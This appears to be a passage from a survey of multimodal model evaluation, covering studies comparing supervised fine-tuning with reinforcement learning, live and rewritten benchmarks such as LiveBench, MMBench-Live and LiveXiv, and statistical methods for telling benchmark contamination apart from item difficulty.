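The most debated held-out tests of recent years concern the training method. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks in which they could change one condition at a time. In the first, a card game, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test of a new rule. A separate visual test used red cards after training on black ones. In the second task, the model had to follow directions through real streets, and the tests switched from compass directions to "left" and "right", or from New York to other cities.

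Both methods started from the same partly trained version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and used the same amount of computing. These are the results with images.

| Condition changed | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Kind of directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

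Scores rose with reinforcement learning and fell with supervised fine-tuning in every case, but some of the differences are less informative than they look. The percentages for new cities are what 18 routes would give with 3 successes before training, 2 after supervised fine-tuning and 14 after reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning may have lowered the total by only one route. In the card game with images, supervised fine-tuning also scored lower than reinforcement learning under the training rule, even after ten more runs with other settings, and it made the model worse at reading the cards. Because the model did badly even under the conditions it trained on, memorisation is a poor explanation for its results.

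Letting the model check and revise its answer more times also helped. In the text version of the game, reinforcement learning improved the score under the new rule by 6.0 points with up to ten checks, but by only 0.5 with one.

Later studies question whether the training method is responsible. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the text version of the card game. The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

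| Training | Training rule (10, 10, 10) | New rule (5, 5, 5) | Chu's new rule (11, 12, 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised, answers with varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% |
| Supervised, worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% |
| Supervised, both | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% |

The first model had learned to ignore the rule in the prompt, because the rule never changed in training. When the team stated a new rule but scored the answers by the old one, the model succeeded 68% of the time. Varying the rule in training largely fixed this when the new rule made face cards worth 5. It didn't help with Chu and colleagues' own rule, which also requires arithmetic with numbers above 10 that hadn't occurred in training. Their held-out rule therefore tests both following a new rule and doing arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers,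 and only worked reasoning helped with the arithmetic.

These results depend partly on reinforcement learning, because the worked reasoning came from a model trained with it. Lin and colleagues also chose the version of each model with the highest average score on the test conditions, which inflates all the figures somewhat.

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, which is that GRPO effectively skips the hardest examples, because all the sampled answers are wrong and earn the same reward. To test this, they removed those examples from the supervised training data as well. They trained Qwen2.5-VL models to name objects in ordinary photographs or find them from a description, then tested them on artistic pictures, unusually difficult photographs and new kinds of description.

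| Model | Supervised, all data | GRPO | Supervised, hard examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.5 | 58.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.6 | 59.5 | 61.1 |

(The figures are averages over four tests with changed conditions. The paper prints 62.1 for the last one, but the four scores average 61.1.)

Removing the hard examples was enough for supervised training to outperform GRPO on average, though GRPO still led on two of the four tests for the smaller model and on one for the larger. Removing them also lowered accuracy on the original kind of photograph by 2 to 3 points, so the model with the best score on seen data was not the most accurate under new conditions.

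Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that supervised fine-tuning of language models generalised as well as reinforcement learning when both had the same total budget of generated answers. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that many comparisons of the two methods measure how well a model keeps old abilities, not whether it gains new ones that transfer. Chu and colleagues' tests support a claim about their own training data and settings, but they are weak evidence that supervised fine-tuning in general only memorises.

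### When a held-out test becomes a target

Researchers can also test models on questions whose usual answers differ from those in training. In 2017, *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* introduced VQA-CP, which rearranges the questions of the VQA datasets to create this difference for each type of question. The usual answer to one type might be "yes" in training and "no" in the test. Existing models did much worse on VQA-CP than on the original split, which is good evidence that they had relied on common answers.

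Later scores on VQA-CP are harder to interpret. According to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), almost all the methods published for it were designed to do well on its particular test set. A developer who knows that the common answers differ between the training and test data can raise the score by training a model to avoid answers that were common in training, without improving its use of the image. This can happen even if no test questions leak, as long as developers know about the difference and can keep trying until the score goes up.

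## Benchmarks built from new or rewritten items

A fixed test set becomes less useful as developers train on it or tune their methods to it. Benchmark makers can respond by producing items that a model can't have trained on. They either write questions about material published after the model's training ended, or alter the pictures and questions of an existing benchmark.

### LiveBench

Alongside the overlap search in *LMMs-Eval*, Zhang and colleagues built LiveBench (2024), a multimodal benchmark that shares its name with an unrelated text-only one. Its questions come from over 60 news outlets and from forums such as Reddit. The pipeline has five steps:

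1. A program takes screenshots of the websites' homepages.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the text, describes the important pictures and notes what is new about each story.
3. A "quiz" model writes questions, answers and marking criteria. The questions range from recognising what a picture shows to creative thinking.
4. Two further models revise the questions and tidy the wording.
5. A scoring model rates each question from 1 to 10 for authenticity, logic and clarity.

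The team collects about 500 questions a month, keeps the best 100 to 300 and removes unsuitable ones by hand. GPT-4o marks the answers.

In September 2024, GPT-4o scored 92.0 out of 100, GPT-4o mini 91.9, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 90.3 and LLaVA-1.5-7B 30.2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that commercial models are further ahead of open ones than older benchmarks suggest, and that contamination of those benchmarks may be one reason. The scores support this only weakly. Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model, scored 85.9, above Gemini 1.5 Pro's 84.5. GPT-4o also marked its own answers, and a judge model may give higher scores to answers in its own style. Three of Claude's four category scores are identical to GPT-4o mini's and don't fit Claude's overall score, so the published table probably contains a copying error.

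### MMBench-Live

Liu and colleagues designed MMBench-Live (2026) to keep the 20 tasks of an older benchmark, MMBench, but replace all its items. For each task, a model looks for recurring features in the original pictures. Many questions about spatial relations, for example, use maps. The program then searches chosen websites, recent Flickr uploads and Google Images, where it accepts only pictures uploaded within the past year. A judge model inspects the top ten results of each search. If fewer than seven suit the task, a language model rewrites the query, for up to three rounds.

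GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash write multiple-choice questions about the pictures, each with an answer and a plan for finding it. Separate tools carry out the plan by detecting objects, estimating depth or reading text. A text-only model then answers the question from the tools' written output, and the program keeps the question only if this answer matches the original.

The first version has 5,900 questions. An update takes one to two hours and costs about $30. The team estimates that building a dataset of this size by hand would take one to two months and cost thousands of dollars or more. In random samples, people judged 96% of the answers correct, which implies about 230 wrong answers in the whole set.

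The team tested six small open models. It also built a second version of the benchmark with Qwen models instead of the GPT models.

| Model | GPT-based version | Qwen-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 83.0% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.4% | 82.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 77.2% | 74.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.8% | 72.1% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 73.9% | 70.7% |

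Both versions rank the models much as MMBench does, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But Qwen3-VL moved from third place to first in the version built partly with Qwen3-VL itself. The choice of models in the pipeline can therefore affect the ranking, at least among close competitors.

Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation with a test they call a proxy, which compares Qwen2.5-VL's confidence on each question with its confidence on a paraphrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.0118 for MMBench and 0.0060 for MMBench-Live, both too large to be chance. The models that wrote the new questions came out after Qwen2.5-VL, so it can't have memorised those questions. The 0.0060 must have another cause, perhaps that the paraphrases are slightly less clear. Memorisation also doesn't easily explain the difference for items with edited pictures, which was 0.038 to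 0.042, several times the figure for the original MMBench. The lower figure for MMBench-Live is therefore only weak evidence that models had memorised MMBench.

### Rewriting existing items

Yang and colleagues (2024) rewrite existing benchmark items with Vision-Language Bootstrapping, which changes the picture, the question or both but keeps the answer. An image editor adds or removes objects suggested by GPT-4V, or extends the picture beyond its original edges. The text edits replace words, rephrase the question, or add a helpful or irrelevant passage.

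InternVL-2, acting as judge, checks whether the original answer still holds. If it doesn't, the program tries again. After five failures it keeps the original item, so a rewritten benchmark can still contain old items. Twenty people reviewed 2,100 samples and found that about 96% of the picture edits and 97% of the text edits preserved the answer. Without the judge, only 81% to 84% of the pictures with added objects passed.

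These are GPT-4o's scores on samples of two benchmarks.

| Change | SEED-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 87.4% |
| Object added | 70.9% | 82.3% |
| Object removed | 78.1% | 89.1% |
| Picture extended | 73.7% | 85.3% |
| Words replaced | 77.0% | 86.6% |
| Sentence rephrased | 75.9% | 85.8% |
| Helpful passage added | 78.3% | 87.6% |
| Irrelevant passage added | 74.7% | 81.1% |

Combining an added object with an irrelevant passage had a much larger effect on MM-Vet, whose questions are open-ended. GPT-4o's score fell from 73.9 to 43.7, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 70.8 to 26.1.

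Yang and colleagues suggest that the drops after text edits fit their earlier evidence of contamination, but difficulty explains the results better than memorisation does. All the edited items are new, yet GPT-4o's scores rose when the edit made the item easier. Even the mildest edits can change the difficulty. One replaced "kitchen" with "cookroom", a word that few English speakers use. A "helpful" passage makes the question "Is there a baseball bat in this image?" easier by describing a batter ready to swing.

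The team repeated its search for contaminated items on the hardest variants and found far fewer matches in public training data. But the search counts two pictures as a match only if their CLIP similarity is above 0.9, and on MMBench the pictures with added objects have an average similarity of 0.815 to their originals. The search would miss many edited pictures even if their originals were in the training data. A model that had memorised an original might still recognise the edited picture, and the memorised answer would still be correct. Park and colleagues' contamination test avoids this problem because it changes the correct answer along with the picture.

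### Other live and private test sets

Scientific papers are another steady source of new pictures. For *LiveXiv*, Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write questions about figures and tables in recent papers. They removed about 30% of the questions because a text-only model could consistently answer them, then removed those whose answers Claude disputed. The first version has 16,328 questions from 250 papers, and the team planned to add a similar number every month. Claude scored 75.4% on figures and 83.5% on tables, far ahead of GPT-4o's 60.3% and 54.5%. Using Claude to filter the questions could have favoured it, although the team reports that the ranking did not change when the two models swapped roles.

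Fu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge*, tested instead whether models know about recent events. Their dataset, LiveVQA, draws on news, YouTube videos and papers from April 2024 to May 2025. Its basic questions ask who or what a picture shows, and its harder ones require further facts about the event. These are GPT-4.1's scores on the news questions.

| Search tool | Basic questions | Harder questions |
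|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 5.2% |
| Text search | 25.0% | 3.6% |
| Image and text search | 42.0% | 27.2% |

Scores without search are low partly because the team discarded questions that at least half of a group of four models, including GPT-4.1, could answer. The scores also reflect missing knowledge more than poor vision, since a model may process the image of a new politician's face accurately but lack the name.

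School competitions supply new problems written by people. According to *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), the organisers of the Kangaroo mathematics contest keep the problems secret until the competition. MathArena, an evaluation platform described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), uses problems from the 2025 contest to test visual reasoning. Each problem's text and drawing appear in a single image.

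A private test set goes further, because its owner never publishes the questions. Shabtay and colleagues mention Scale AI's SEAL, but class it as text-only. The new versions of the CharXiv chart questions that Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 can serve the same purpose for images, as long as nobody publishes them. However, outsiders can't check a private set for wrong answers or for questions that don't need the picture.

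### Are new items free of contamination?

Zhang and colleagues describe the multimodal LiveBench as having "zero contamination", and Shabtay and colleagues call LiveXiv "contamination-free". The title of the 2024 paper on a different, text-only LiveBench also used "contamination-free", but the 2025 version replaced it with "contamination-limited". The weaker term is more accurate for multimodal benchmarks too.

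A new page can contain an old picture, since news sites often illustrate stories with archive photographs and people upload old photographs to Flickr. MMBench-Live's one-year limit applies to the date of upload, not the date the picture was taken. Even a new photograph can show a familiar subject. One of the benchmark's sample questions asks which famous landmark a picture shows, and the answer is the Louvre. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that updates can't remove a model's memory of common objects, scenes and styles.

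Some of LiveVQA's material could also have been in Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data. Fu and colleagues set out to collect material from after the models' training ended, but their collection starts in April 2024, and they list Gemini 2.5 Pro's training cut-off as January 2025.

A model that searches the web can find the answer during the test, regardless of its training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three forms of this contamination. The search results may include links that reveal the benchmark's name or question numbers, the article the question was based on, or the answer itself. The second form is hard to avoid for questions based on news. Finding such material is part of the task in LiveVQA, so the jump from 5.2% to 27.2% legitimately measures search, although the same jump on a test of visual reasoning would count as contamination.

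Testing can leak private questions, because the benchmark's owner has to send the pictures and questions to any model that runs only on a company's servers. The company's terms may rule out training on them, but outsiders usually can't verify this. Keeping the reference answers secret helps only a little, because the company can have people or other models answer the questions. Testing a downloadable model on the owner's computers avoids the problem.

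Finally, later models can train on test items once they are published. Shabtay and colleagues, for example, post each version of LiveXiv online. The 2025 Kangaroo problems were new to a model trained in 2024, but a model trained in 2026 could have seen them with their solutions. A claim that a test is uncontaminated therefore needs both the items' publication date and the date the model's training ended.

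### Why a lower score on new items isn't enough

A model may score lower on a benchmark's new version because it had memorised items from the old one, or because the new questions are harder, cover less familiar topics or have more wrong reference answers. If 4% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 96%. The new version can also be easier. DeepSeek-VL scored 78.3% on MMBench in Yang and colleagues' study and 83.0% on MMBench-Live, although differences in how the two teams ran the tests may have contributed to the gap.

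Comparing rankings instead of scores removes only changes that affect all models equally. Shabtay and colleagues compared 17 models' rankings on LiveXiv with their rankings on three older benchmarks of charts, documents and diagrams. Two related models, InternLM-XComposer2.5 and an earlier version, fell by more than four places on average, which the team treats as a possible sign of contamination. But the models might also have fallen because they are worse at scientific figures, or because they were trained on the older benchmarks' training splits without seeing any test items.

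The team also made a version of LiveXiv from papers published in 2010, which models are much more likely to have trained on. On the figure questions, Claude scored about 75% and Qwen2-VL about 67% in both this version and the first one. (Some other rows in the 2010 results table seem to have the wrong model names.) Any earlier exposure to the old papers doesn't seem to have helped much, which fits Hayashi and colleagues' finding that seeing an artwork in training didn't help models with new questions about it. However, figures from 2010 may be harder or easier than recent ones, which could hide an effect.

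### Separating difficulty from exposure

To compare different versions of a benchmark, a tester needs something that stays the same. LiveXiv uses a few older models for this. Shabtay and colleagues assume that a model with skill θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

When a new version appears, the team retests only three to five of the older models. Because the team already has estimates of these models' skill, their answers show how hard the new questions are. The formula then predicts the other models' scores, which cuts testing by about 75% to 85%.

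The same formula can help detect exposure if one of the models is clean. Suppose a clean model scores 70% on the old items and 60% on the new ones, and the items within each set are equally hard. The formula implies that the new items' greater difficulty lowers every model's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by the same amount, which is 0.44 here. A model that scored 90% on the old items should then score about 85% on the new ones. If it scores only 78%, exposure could explain the remaining gap of about 7 points. Subtracting the two models' drops would leave only 2 points, because it ignores that the same change in log-odds moves a score less when the score is near 100%.

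A model whose weights were fixed before the new items appeared cannot have been trained on them. For the old items, the tester needs a model that predates the old benchmark or one whose training data is fully public and can be checked. Such models are often weak, so when they are used to judge a much stronger model, the result depends heavily on the formula used for the comparison. The result will also be misleading if the new topics suit one model better than the other.

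Anchor items, which are questions that appear in every version of a benchmark, are another fixed point for comparing versions. If a model scores lower on the new questions but matches earlier models on the anchors, the new questions are probably harder. The benchmark's owner has to keep the anchors private, or later models could train on them. LiveXiv never repeats its questions, so it has no anchor items.

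In the most direct test, a benchmark's makers split the items at random before release, publish one half and keep the other private. Random assignment makes the halves alike, on average, in difficulty, topics and error rate. If a later model scores clearly higher on the public half, exposure is the likely cause. With 1,000 items in each half and scores near 70%, the difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so the test can detect only fairly large effects. It also can't detect gains that carry over to the private half, such as those from learning the benchmark's usual answers.

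### Coverage, cost and contamination

Zhang and colleagues argue that a benchmark can't combine wide coverage, low cost and freedom from contamination. They point out that large collections of public datasets are cheap and broad but easy to contaminate. Public "arenas", where users compare models' answers to their own questions, avoid most contamination, but collecting tens of thousands of human judgements is expensive. Each of their own tools falls short on one of these goals. LMMs-Eval Lite runs a small, representative sample of many older datasets, so it remains open to contamination. LiveBench uses fresh material and is fairly cheap but covers mostly news. The team presents the trade-off as an assumption and leaves open whether someone could overcome it.

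Shabtay and colleagues argue that much of the work LiveBench requires is avoidable. Its manual checks make it hard to expand, and grading open-ended answers with another model is slow and can introduce bias. Their benchmark, LiveXiv, uses automatic checks and multiple-choice questions instead. On a manually verified sample of 1,000 questions, models' scores differed from their scores on the full set by only about 2 points on average. LiveXiv reduces the work but doesn't widen the coverage, because it includes only scientific papers.

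MMBench-Live challenges the trade-off more strongly, because it covers 20 tasks for about $30 per update, excluding the cost of testing models. At that low price, some of its answers are wrong, and its ranking depends on which models built the benchmark. Its tasks are also fixed and the team has published the project, so a developer could build similar questions from other pictures and train on them, which would be close to training-split exposure.
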